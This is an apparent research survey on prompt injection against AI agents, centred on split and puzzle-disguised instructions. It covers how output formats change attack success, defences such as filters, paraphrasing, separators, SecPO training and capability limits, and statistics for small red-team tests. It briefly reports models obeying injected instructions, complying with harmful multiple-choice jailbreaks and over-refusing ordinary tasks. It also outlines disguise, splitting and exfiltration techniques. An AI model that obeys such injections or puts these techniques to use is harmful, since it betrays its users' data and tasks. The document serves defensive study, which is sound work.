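Less room to reason could also help the attacker, because the model would have less chance to recognise the attack. This would fit Fu and colleagues' finding that one model became safer when it reasoned more. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two effects could combine.

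| Attack and output format | Assembles | Obeys | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split string, free text | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Split string, label only | 85% | 40% | 34% |
| Anagram, free text | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Anagram, label only | 15% | 40% | 6% |

Here the strict format makes the split string more successful and the anagram less successful. Measuring only the final success rate of one disguise would not show this difference.

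### Does a strict format remove the option to refuse?

In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how the lack of a refusal option affects jailbreaks. They turned harmful requests into multiple-choice questions with four harmful answers. In Chinese, GPT-4o complied with 1.0% of the original requests, but with 31.0% when it had to choose an answer and explain it. The researchers then added a fifth option, to refuse, to the English versions. The table shows the models' compliance rates in per cent.

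| Model | Four harmful options | With an option to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7 | 6.7 |

The extra option helped every model, but it hardly helped Llama, which chose it only 2% of the time. No software stopped the models from refusing in their own words, as Llama did in another third of cases, so the effect came from how the question presented the choice. An application that allowed only the labels as answers would block those refusals, so the risk could be greater.

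This result applies only partly to injections. A model that faces a jailbreak should refuse the request, but one that finds an injection should ignore it and finish the user's task. In the grant example, the model can still give the correct answer, "reject". A strict format removes the safe answer only if every permitted answer helps the attacker, as when an agent must make a tool call and the only tool sends an email.

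If a model must answer with a fixed label, it cannot warn the user or ask a question. By contrast, in Watson and colleagues' experiment, Claude sometimes used a field for compliance notes to report an injection. GPT-5 foiled many of Hofer and colleagues' attacks by asking questions, which it could not have done if the application had required an immediate tool call.

The "review" label gives the model another way to respond to a suspicious document, but some models may not use it. *PhantomFill* (2026) examined what models do when a required field has no honest answer. Many invented one. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus mostly avoided this by breaking the format, writing prose instead of JSON in 40 of 40 and 39 of 53 trials respectively. The only configuration that avoided both problems completely combined a frontier model with a schema that let the model say it had no answer.

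### Has anyone tested disguised attacks across output formats?

Nobody appears to have compared split or puzzle injections across free text, fixed labels, schemas and tool calls. Sahoo and colleagues provide the closest evidence, but they tested disguised injections with only one strict format. They had 13 models review scientific papers and return JSON with a score and a written justification for each of seven criteria. The total score determined whether the paper was accepted.

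Two of the 15 attacks resemble the disguises discussed here. One adapts Liu and colleagues' disguise-and-reconstruction method, and the other presents the instruction as a logic puzzle. The table shows the reported increase in acceptances, in per cent, for seven of the models.

| Model | Disguise and reconstruction | Logic puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 22B | 86 | 51 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 | 82 |
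| gpt-oss 20B | 4 | 47 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 |

A strict schema didn't protect the weakest models from disguised injections. The attacks also didn't depend on a user asking for a puzzle, because the models' task was to review a paper. But the disguise may not have been necessary, since both models were easy to influence with readable text. Attacks that cited false evidence for a paper's quality raised acceptances by 61% on Mistral Small and 69% on Gemma 3.

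The required justifications also gave the models space to work out a hidden instruction before they finished the review. An application that accepted only "approve", "reject" or "review" might not give them that space. The scoring counted refusals and invalid JSON as failed attacks, so a score of zero could mean that a model ignored the injection, refused to continue or broke the format.

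## Which defences work against split and disguised instructions?

The most dependable defence against disguised instructions is to limit what the agent can do, because limits work even if nobody recognises the disguise. The other defences act earlier. A filter can block the text before the model reads it, rewriting can break up the payload before the model assembles it, and training can make the model ignore the assembled instruction. Researchers have mostly tested these defences on complete, readable instructions, so estimates of how well they work against fragments and puzzles are partly guesswork.

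### Can a filter undo the disguise first?

Before checking a text, a filter can reverse some disguises by decoding base64, deleting invisible characters and joining neighbouring strings, such as "blue tea" and "pot" into "blue teapot". To read an anagram, the filter needs a model that can solve puzzles, which makes checking every document slower and more expensive.

It may be easier to look for the request to join or solve something. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested injections that tried to make agents leak a dummy secret. A separate model whose only task was to identify injections flagged every reworded version and raised no false alarms. A rule in the agent's own prompt was less reliable. The attacks' success rate fell from 31.9% to zero when the rule forbade revealing the secret "in any form", but was 48.8% when the rule named particular behaviours without that phrase. These attacks reworded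 the instruction instead of splitting it, and the agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o mini.

Ready-made filters vary widely in accuracy. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) tested three of them on one example of each of 15 attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard missed four, including the split payload. ProtectAI's filter missed one. Deepset's caught all 15 but also flagged 6 of 20 harmless texts. The other two flagged none of the 20, but a filter that wrongly flags 14% of harmless texts would still get that result about 5% of the time.

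The same filter can also work in one environment and fail in another. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tested Prompt Guard 2 and DataFilter in three AgentDojo environments with an agent running on Qwen3-235B. DataFilter removes suspicious passages and keeps the rest. The table shows attack success rates as percentages.

| Environment and attack | No defence | Prompt Guard 2 | DataFilter |
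|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, fixed | 85.4 | 9.7 | 42.4 |
| Banking, adaptive | 81.9 | 19.4 | 41.0 |
| Slack, fixed | 100.0 | 82.9 | 38.1 |
| Slack, adaptive | 75.2 | 48.6 | 65.7 |
| Travel, fixed | 76.4 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| Travel, adaptive | 55.0 | 51.4 | 35.0 |

Prompt Guard 2 stopped most of the banking attacks, but the share of user tasks the agent completed under the fixed attack fell from 73.6% to 35.4%. In the travel environment, DataFilter stopped all the fixed attacks but not all the adaptive ones. Without a defence, however, the adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the fixed ones in all three environments.

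### What does it cost to check a whole session?

The 2026 survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* reports that guard-model filters become less effective when attackers spread instructions over several turns. The obvious remedy is to keep earlier messages, documents and tool outputs so that the filter can check them together.

The filter has no information about which items belong together. Suppose a session contains 50 items and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts, with independent errors. If it checks each item alone, about 5% of harmless sessions will set off a false alarm. If it checks every pair of items, it makes 1,225 checks, and about 71% of harmless sessions will set one off.

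Checking the session as one long text avoids checking pairs, but long inputs can weaken defences. *LongPIBench* (2026) placed the same attack in an abstract, in an abstract with two more sections, and in a full scientific paper. Defences that worked on short inputs let more attacks through as the harmless text grew. Even when the text was cut into segments, no detector achieved a good balance between missed attacks and false alarms. Segmenting can also separate the fragments of a split instruction again.

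### Does paraphrasing destroy the puzzle?

A second model can rewrite untrusted text before the agent reads it. A paraphrase of the anagram document would probably drop or change the letters "optate", leaving the agent nothing to unscramble. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injections, the prompt for this defence limits the rewriting model to neutral, factual information but requires it to copy code, file paths, structured data and numbers exactly.

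Those exceptions protect useful content, but a fragment could survive in a code comment or a file name. Paraphrasing is also weak against an instruction whose meaning is split across sentences, because each sentence can read like a fact that a faithful paraphrase would keep. The rewriting model could also help the attacker by solving the anagram and including the answer in its paraphrase.

The drawback is that useful content may disappear without anyone noticing. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can avoid obeying an injected instruction either by treating it as data or by leaving it out. A test that records only obedience counts both as secure. If a user wants a translation of a letter that ends "please call before Friday", a defence that deletes that sentence passes the test, but the user misses the deadline. Hermon and colleagues measured security and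 faithfulness on 1,168 test items and found a trade-off between them across models and defences.

### Do separators stop a model from obeying?

Another approach leaves the text intact and marks where it begins and ends, so that the model can tell data from instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which one such method, spotlighting, cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%. Its inventors warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. In the newer AgentDojo tests described above, spotlighting did not reduce the success of the fixed banking attack, which worked 86.8% of the time with spotlighting and 85.4% without it.

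Dorzhiev and Liu studied a defence that picks a pair of separators at random for each request. The original version draws from a fixed pool, so an attacker who learns a separator can reuse it. Their version generates a new pair each time. They tested both versions against an urgent-sounding leetspeak payload with a harmless marker phrase. Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model and separators. The intervals in the table are calculated from the reported success rates.

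| Model | Success with pool | Success with new pairs | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 38% | 50 points | 39 to 61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 38% | 7 points | −7 to 21 |

For DeepSeek, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.38 × 0.62/100) ≈ 0.070

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 14 points on either side of the observed 7, so the results are compatible with anything from a 21-point reduction to a 7-point increase, including no effect. The experiment was too small to tell whether new separators help on DeepSeek. It does show that the benefit was smaller than on Llama, because the two reductions differ by 43 points with a margin of about 18. Dorzhiev and Liu suggest that the benefit grows with a model's initial vulnerability, but two models are too few to establish that.

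Dorzhiev and Liu also tried a payload-splitting attack on Llama, 30 times with the pool of separators and 30 times with new pairs. It succeeded 26 times with the pool and four times with new pairs. The paper gives a margin of error of 9 percentage points for 30 trials, but it should be about 17 for a rate near 50%. Even so, the drop is too large for chance to explain. They attribute it to the unpredictability of the new separators, which is doubtful because the attack was a fixed text and no separator leaked. The new separators also contain a long code, so their appearance may have mattered more than their unpredictability.

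### How does SecPO train a model to ignore injected instructions?

Developers can also train a model not to obey instructions in untrusted data. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) improved on Meta-SecAlign, which they call the best-defended model until then. Both methods train on ordinary tasks whose data contains an added instruction from another task. The right response completes the user's task, and the wrong one follows the added instruction.

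Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rewards a model for favouring the right response more than a reference model does. The reference is the undefended model reading the same injected text. Chen and colleagues saw this as a flaw because DPO keeps the trained model close to the reference, which often obeys injections. SecPO instead uses the undefended model's behaviour on the text without the injection as its reference.

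If R is the probability of the right response divided by that of the wrong one, the quantity that SecPO minimises is

loss = −log σ(β × [log R(trained model, injected text) − log R(original model, clean text)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. DPO uses the same formula but replaces "clean text" with "injected text".

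Suppose the original model is 20 times as likely to give the wrong response as the right one when it reads the injection, but 1,000 times as likely to give the right one when it reads the clean text. A half-trained model that gives both responses the same probability already does better than DPO's reference but much worse than SecPO's. With β at 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, its loss is 0.55 under DPO and 1.10 under SecPO, so SecPO pushes the model harder to improve.

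The second change was to train on stronger attacks. For each training example, one language model proposed eight injections in each of 30 rounds, another scored them, and the best of the 240 went into the training data. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for a small Llama model. The researchers then reused the attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against that model.

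| Test | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 26.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| SEP instruction tasks, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 100.0 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| DTaP agent tasks, fixed attacks | 50.8 | 45.9 | 7.6 |

Meta-SecAlign looks almost as good as SecPO against the fixed AgentDojo attack, but the adaptive attack succeeds against it nearly as often as against the original model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2026), which introduced that adaptive attack, found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. SecPO is a partial exception, and it also raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90.

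### Which attacks still worked against SecPO?

Chen and colleagues examined seven successful attacks from AgentDojo and 140 from DTaP. In many of them, the attacker presented the action they wanted as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, a user asked the agent to repair a Python environment. According to the project's README file, the tests would pass only if the agent also created a program that used a weak hashing method. The agent repaired the environment and created the program. In 75 of the 140 DTaP cases, the agent also completed the user's task.

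A split payload would need a similarly natural reconstruction cue, and nobody has reported testing SecPO against such a payload. Chen and colleagues report that attacks with multiple injections succeeded in four of 123 cases, but their published example repeats the same complete request in three places. In one of their training examples, the injected instruction asks the model to write an anagram, but the instruction itself isn't disguised.

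This gap matters because the base model that SecPO protects, Qwen3.6-27B, was much more vulnerable to split instructions than to complete ones in Lee and colleagues' tests. SecPO may remove that difference if it has taught the model to distrust the source of a text whatever its wording. There is some evidence that it has, because the training used only text but also stopped every attack with instructions written on images, even after 1,600 attempts. The researchers have released their model, so others could repeat the split attack on it.

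SecPO had little effect on ordinary performance. The trained Qwen model completed 90.7% of AgentDojo tasks without an attack, compared with 89.7% for the original. SecPO relies on the application to label untrusted text correctly, and Chen and colleagues tested it with the model's reasoning switched off. Other secure models seem to lose more ordinary performance. Claude Opus 5 completed only 70.0% of the tasks in AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. The researchers attribute much of the shortfall to excessive refusals.

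### Why can limits on actions ignore the disguise?

A permission check examines the action an agent proposes, which is the same however the instruction was written. If an agent can't email anyone outside the company, an instruction to send the payroll file to a stranger fails whether it arrived in plain English or as a word puzzle. The block makes the last factor in the four-step formula zero, so this attack fails however often the model assembles and obeys the payload.

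Limits on tool use have to come from outside the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that the software work out which tools a task requires and make only those available, instead of accepting whatever tool the model names. For example, an agent that summarises reports doesn't need a tool for deleting them.

*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the agent that acts. In its example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write. A second model with no access to files or the network reads each report and answers one question with "yes", "no" or "unclear". Software converts any other reply to "unclear" and passes only the resulting word to the acting agent. Even an injection that takes over the second model completely can change only which of the three words arrives. That gives the attacker at most log₂ 3, or about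 1.6, bits of influence per call. *PIPES* (2026) describes related designs that let only values of restricted types cross from untrusted text. All these designs lose detail that the acting agent might need.

Strict limits can also prevent useful work. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) studied a coding agent that had to upload a status report. A strict sandbox prevented all observed harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless tasks in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. When a program outside the sandbox sent requests to an approved service on the agent's behalf, the uploads worked again, but injected instructions could add secrets to them.

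The researchers then blocked uploads that contained a complete line from a secret file. Harmless tasks still worked, but two attacks succeeded by sending the secret value without the label in front of it. Once a defence has to judge the content of an upload, the attacker can disguise the outgoing data instead of the instruction. Only limits on the action or its destination avoid this problem, but an approved destination can still forward data. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) describes this in EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot, where an approved Microsoft address passed a request on to the attacker.

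Asking the user to confirm an action lets a person judge cases that a fixed rule can't. The request has to show the recipient and the exact content, because a question such as "Continue with the upload?" doesn't tell the user what is being sent or to whom. If the agent asks too often, users may start approving everything, so confirmation is best kept for actions that could cause serious harm or are hard to reverse.

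### What if the steps are harmful only in combination?

Checking each action separately can miss what *AGATE* (2026) calls compositional attacks, in which every individual step is permitted. Reading a file and forwarding a message may both be legitimate, but whether the combination does harm depends on their order, details and authorisation. AGATE keeps a record of where information came from and what the user authorised across the agent's operations. It also notes that checks on tool calls are limited because a permitted call can start other programs or remote services whose effects the check can't detect.

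*Unsafe Only in Combination* gives the example of an untrusted message, a private database and a tool that sends data out, which are each useful alone but make data theft possible when combined. The paper proposes a shield that models the danger of such combinations instead of rating each part separately.

A basic version of this idea would let an agent use any two of the three in one session. An agent that had read a stranger's email and then opened the salary database could no longer send anything outside the company. This rule would stop the theft even if the instruction were split between ten emails, because it doesn't depend on the emails' content. But a support assistant that answers customers' emails using their account records needs all three, so its developer would have to allow an exception, such as for replies that contain only the sender's own data.

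Narrower permissions make such exceptions safer. A capability is a permission for particular operations on a particular object, such as writing to one folder. An attacker can use injected text to request a capability but not to create one. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), whose title refers to this idea, presents a capability-based design for coding agents.

### What can the attacker still change?

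Limits on actions don't guarantee that an agent's answer is true. In the bug-report example, an injection can still change the answer from "no" to "yes". *SPILLWAY* (2026), which checks the targets of an agent's actions, says that no such check can catch injected text in an answer or injected content sent to a legitimate recipient. *Kairos* (2026), which controls what leaves an agent's isolated environment, does not cover harm caused by the response text alone. These are large exceptions, since Claude accepted false values in nearly half of the relevant trials by Watson and colleagues.

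Detecting instructions doesn't solve this either, because a false statement may not contain any. The detector DataSentinel gives a model a test instruction and flags any text that makes the model abandon it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* points out that text that merely makes a false claim wouldn't make the model do this. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which screening caught none of 360 cases of false information in an agent's memory.

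*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment by Thornton in which comments falsely claiming that a program had already been audited didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. Where a false answer would do harm, the application can check the model's answer against a source the attacker doesn't control. For example, it can compare the price on an invoice with the original purchase order. *PIPES* similarly screens information by how plausible it is and what privileges its source has.

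## How much can a small test show?

A small test can show that an attack works, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often. Suppose a tester gives a model the split "blue teapot" document 20 times and the phrase appears in six of the responses. The measured success rate is 30%, but another 20 runs with the same model and document might produce four successes or nine. This chance variation, called sampling error, remains even if the test is realistic and the tester scores every response correctly.

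### What true rates could produce the result?

A confidence interval is a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The usual level is 95%, which means that if many testers repeated the experiment and each calculated an interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. With k successes in n trials and p = k/n, the textbook formula is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

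For six successes in 20 trials, this is 0.3 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/20), or 10% to 50%.

The formula breaks down in small tests. With no successes in 20 trials it gives 0 ± 0, as if the tester could be certain that the attack never works. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it on simulated evaluations in which they knew the true rate. Even with 100 trials, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

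[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives 15% to 52% for six successes in 20 trials, and 0% to 16% for none.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items and also recommends the Wilson interval for success rates. He advises against the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results. If all 20 attempts in a test fail, for example, every resample contains only failures, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff he bases only loosely on the simulations.

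A small test leaves the true success rate uncertain even when nearly every attack succeeds. *PuzzleMask*, Check Point Research's September 2026 test of puzzle attacks, reports 17 successes in 18 trials, with an interval of 74.2% to 99.8% for the success rate.

### What do 20 failures rule out?

If the true success rate is p, the chance of 20 independent failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at the 95% level:

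(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

Zero successes in 20 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. This bound is one-sided because the tester is asking only how high the rate could be. The Wilson interval above ends slightly higher, at 16%, mainly because it is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

An attack that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of failing every trial in a 20-trial test. A tester who then wrote "the model resisted the attack" would be right about those 20 trials, but an attacker who sent the same document to 1,000 users could still expect about 50 successes.

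### How quickly do repeated attempts add up?

If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%, using the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)^k with p = 0.01 and k = 100.

The figure is lower when attacks never succeed against some targets, where a target is one combination of model, task and attack objective. In each row of this invented example, the average success rate for a single attempt is 1%.

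| Share of targets that can yield | Chance per attempt on those targets | Targets that yield within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 63% |
| Half | 2% | 43% |
| One in ten | 10% | 10% |

The second row is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^100). In the third row, the attack succeeds early against nearly every vulnerable target, so further attempts add almost no successes. Any variation between targets has this effect, even if none is completely immune.

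Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the variation between targets to forecast long attacks from short ones. They assume that the success probabilities of the targets follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The forecast for N attempts, based on a test with n, is then

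success within N = 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n/N)^α

The tester estimates α from how often the attack succeeded against each target. A small α means that many targets are almost immune. If the attack succeeds against 40% of targets within 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 70% when α is 0.3 but 52% when it is 0.1. In jailbreak tests, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract (1.25 according to its introduction), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The formula assumes that the attack eventually succeeds against every target, so it would overstate the success of very long attacks if some targets are immune.

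The ranking of two attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to a prompt's text worked less often than a specially trained attack model on the first attempt, but more often within 15 attempts. A comparison is therefore unfair if one attack had more tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues compared a method that could draw up to 25 responses per request with one that drew a single response in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). The first method led by 32 percentage points, but trailed by 50 when both could draw five responses. The researchers also changed how the first method searched, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

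Repeated attempts also magnify scoring errors. If an automated judge wrongly counts 1% of failed responses as successes, 63% of immune targets will appear vulnerable after 100 attempts.

### What have tests with repeated attempts found?

NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, gives an early measurement of how repeated attempts raise an attack's success rate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested indirect injection on AgentDojo against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five attack objectives, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had succeeded independently with a 57% chance, the rate after 25 would have been 1 − 0.43^25, or almost 100%, so some objectives must have been much harder than others. Five objectives are too few to say much about attacks with different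 aims.

NIST's newer account, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, covers the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed and emphasises that people found at least one successful attack against every model. Each model faced roughly 20,000 attempts on average, so even a true success rate of 0.015% would produce at least one success 95% of the time. The finding shows that no model was immune, but the success rates are much better for comparing models.

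Real attackers usually learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't independent. *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, gave an adaptive attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. The table shows results for four of the seven agents it tested. The third column shows what the formula for independent attempts predicts from the first-attempt rate.

| Model | First attempt | Predicted for 64 independent attempts | Measured with up to 64 adaptive attempts |
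|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |

The formula predicted too little success against GPT-5.5 and Haiku, where revising the attack helped far more than repeating it could have. It predicted too much against Sonnet 5, where the attacker seems to have failed on many tasks no matter what it tried. Sampling error alone can't explain the gap on GPT-5.5. Its first-attempt rate corresponds to five successes in 1,024 tasks, for which the Wilson interval is 0.21% to 1.14%, and even at 1.14% the formula would predict only 52% after 64 attempts. Ranking the four models by first-attempt rate would have made GPT-5.5 look the most resistant and Sonnet 5 the third most, although Sonnet 5 was by far the most resistant to an adaptive attacker.

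The number of attempts before a success also varies greatly. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge to attack an email assistant, successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier (standard deviation 426) and 506 against a defence that used a language model as judge (standard deviation 948). If every submission had the same small chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the mean. Against the classifier it was almost five times the mean, which suggests that some teams or tasks had far better chances than others. The averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate how hard the defences were to beat.

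*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite measure, counting a target only if every attempt on it succeeds, which shows whether an attack is reliable. Suppose an attack succeeds 50% of the time on average and is tried ten times on each target. If every target has the same 50% chance on each attempt, all ten attempts will succeed on only about 0.1% of targets (0.5^10). If the attack always works on half the targets and never works on the rest, that figure is 50%. A tester who tries each target only once can't distinguish these cases.

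### Why are 100 runs sometimes worth only ten?

The bound of 14% for 20 failures applies to independent trials. Suppose a tester writes five templates, each with its own fragments and reconstruction cue, and runs each one 20 times. Runs of the same template tend to have the same result, because they share the wording that makes the attack work or fail. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity, from 0 if runs of one template are no more alike than runs of different templates to 1 if runs of the same template always agree.

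With m runs per template, the variance of the measured success rate is larger than for independent trials by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.5, this is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 100 runs give about as much information as 100/10.5 ≈ 9.5 independent runs. If 30 of the 100 succeed, the Wilson interval is 22% to 40% when the tester treats all the runs as independent, and 11% to 61% when the sample size is corrected to 9.5. More repeats of the same templates would hardly help, because as m grows, the effective number of runs approaches but never exceeds the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 5/0.5 = 10.

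Whether to make this correction depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of new guidance, distinguishes performance on the exact items in a test from performance on the wider population of similar items. Repeats are useful evidence of how often these five templates work. But if the tester wants to estimate how often split instructions of this kind work, the choice of templates is also a source of error, and the interval has to be wider. For example, the 100 trials per condition in Dorzhiev and Liu's separator study all used the same payload, so they can't show how well the separators work with other payloads.

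The effect can be large in real evaluations. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems from a benchmark that creates many variants of each problem template. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 percentage points when all 100 problems came from different templates, and 9.2 when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Intervals that ignored the templates were equally narrow in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a more extreme case, an evaluation set of 17,942 rows that came from only nine sentences.

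The correlation has to be estimated separately for each kind of test, so a value measured on maths problems can't be assumed to hold for injections. A test with five templates gives a poor estimate of it. Qiu recommends using earlier results on the same benchmark, or a pilot with several variants from each of at least 15 sources. Even then, a correlation measured on one model may not apply to another.

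### Why does the best of 20 variants look better than it is?

A tester who tries many variants of an attack and reports the best one will usually overstate its success rate. Suppose there are 20 variants, each with a true success rate of 10%, and each gets ten trials. The chance that a particular variant succeeds at least three times is

1 − (0.9^10 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9^8) ≈ 7.0%

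The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.070)^20, or about 77%. So the tester will probably find a variant with a measured rate of 30% or more, even though all 20 are equally weak. The tester can't detect this problem from the usual interval, because the Wilson interval for three successes in ten trials is 11% to 60%, which excludes the true rate.

One remedy is to widen the intervals to account for the number of variants. Arawjo's software does this with the Šidák method, which raises each interval's confidence level so that there is about a 95% chance that all the intervals contain their true rates. With 20 variants, each interval needs a confidence level of 0.95^(1/20), or 99.74%. The interval for three successes in ten trials then becomes 6% to 73%, which includes the true rate but is too wide to be very useful.

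Retesting the winner is better. Its original trials helped it win, so they are biased in its favour, but new trials aren't. In 50 new trials, a variant with a true rate of 10% would succeed five times on average, and the chance that it reached 30% again would be less than one in 10,000. The tester should report the new result alone, because combining it with the old one would bring back part of the bias.

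An automated search needs the same check because it may try hundreds of variants, and some may succeed by luck. Wu and Lim required at least three successes in five new runs. An attack with a true success rate of 10% would pass this test only 0.9% of the time, so the rule would screen out most lucky attacks. It would also screen out most attacks with a true rate of 30%, which would pass only 16% of the time but could still be dangerous to someone who receives them repeatedly.

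Repeating a test on the same task shows only that the attack works on that task. In the January 2025 government tests, the researchers developed new attacks on a random selection of user tasks and measured them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on those other tasks, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. Because those tasks weren't used to develop the new attacks, luck during development can't explain the difference.

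### How many trials does a question need?

How much a small test can show depends on what the tester wants to know. To show with 95% confidence that an attack's success rate is below a limit r, the tester needs ln 0.05/ln(1 − r) failed attacks in a row, rounded up.

| Limit to rule out | Independent trials needed, with no success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

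These numbers are minimums, because a test with even one success fails to establish the limit. If the true rate were 0.5%, the chance of seeing no successes in 299 trials would be only 22% (0.995^299). A tester who expects a rate close to the limit therefore needs many more trials and has to allow for some successes.

To estimate a rate to within a margin d, the tester needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d² independent trials, where p is the expected rate. If the tester has no good guess for p, 50% is the safest choice because it gives the largest number of trials. A margin of ten percentage points then requires 97 trials, and a margin of five requires 385.

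Comparisons usually need more. Suppose the tester asks whether splitting an instruction changes its success rate, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The approximate number of trials for each version is

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 10% one takes 59 trials per version, while distinguishing 30% from 20% takes 291. Detecting a difference of seven points, as in the separator study's DeepSeek result, would have taken about 774 trials per version, but the study used 100. Testing both versions on the same documents usually reduces the number needed, because the two versions tend to succeed on the same documents.

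All these formulas assume independent trials, so a tester who repeats templates has to multiply the required number of trials by the design effect. The next table shows how to get the equivalent of 97 independent trials when ρ is 0.5.

| Runs per template | Templates needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 |
| 2 | 73 | 146 |
| 5 | 59 | 295 |
| 20 | 51 | 1,020 |

Running each template once takes the fewest total runs, but the tester can't estimate ρ. With two runs per template, the tester can estimate ρ and needs 73 templates instead of 97. Going from five runs per template to 20 reduces the number of templates by only eight and requires 725 more runs in total.

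## Do measured success rates match the risk in deployed systems?

Measured success rates usually don't match the risk in deployed systems, and running more trials wouldn't fix this. A success rate depends on what the tester counts as a success, which attacks the test includes and what surrounds the model. A tester can get any of these wrong and still produce a precise number. Success rates also don't measure how often a deployed system receives hostile text or how much damage each successful attack does, and risk depends on both.

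### What counts as a success?

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 split instructions to an agent behind an input filter. The filter passes 90% of them, and the model assembles 60% of those and follows 20% of the ones it assembles. Half of the resulting actions take effect, and a third of those cause a real loss. Suppose also that the model follows a harmless request to print a marker phrase twice as often as a harmful request. These numbers are invented, but a tester could reasonably choose any of the definitions in the table.

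| Definition of success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The text passes the filter | 900 | 90% |
| The model prints a marker phrase | 216 | 21.6% |
| The agent attempts the harmful action | 108 | 10.8% |
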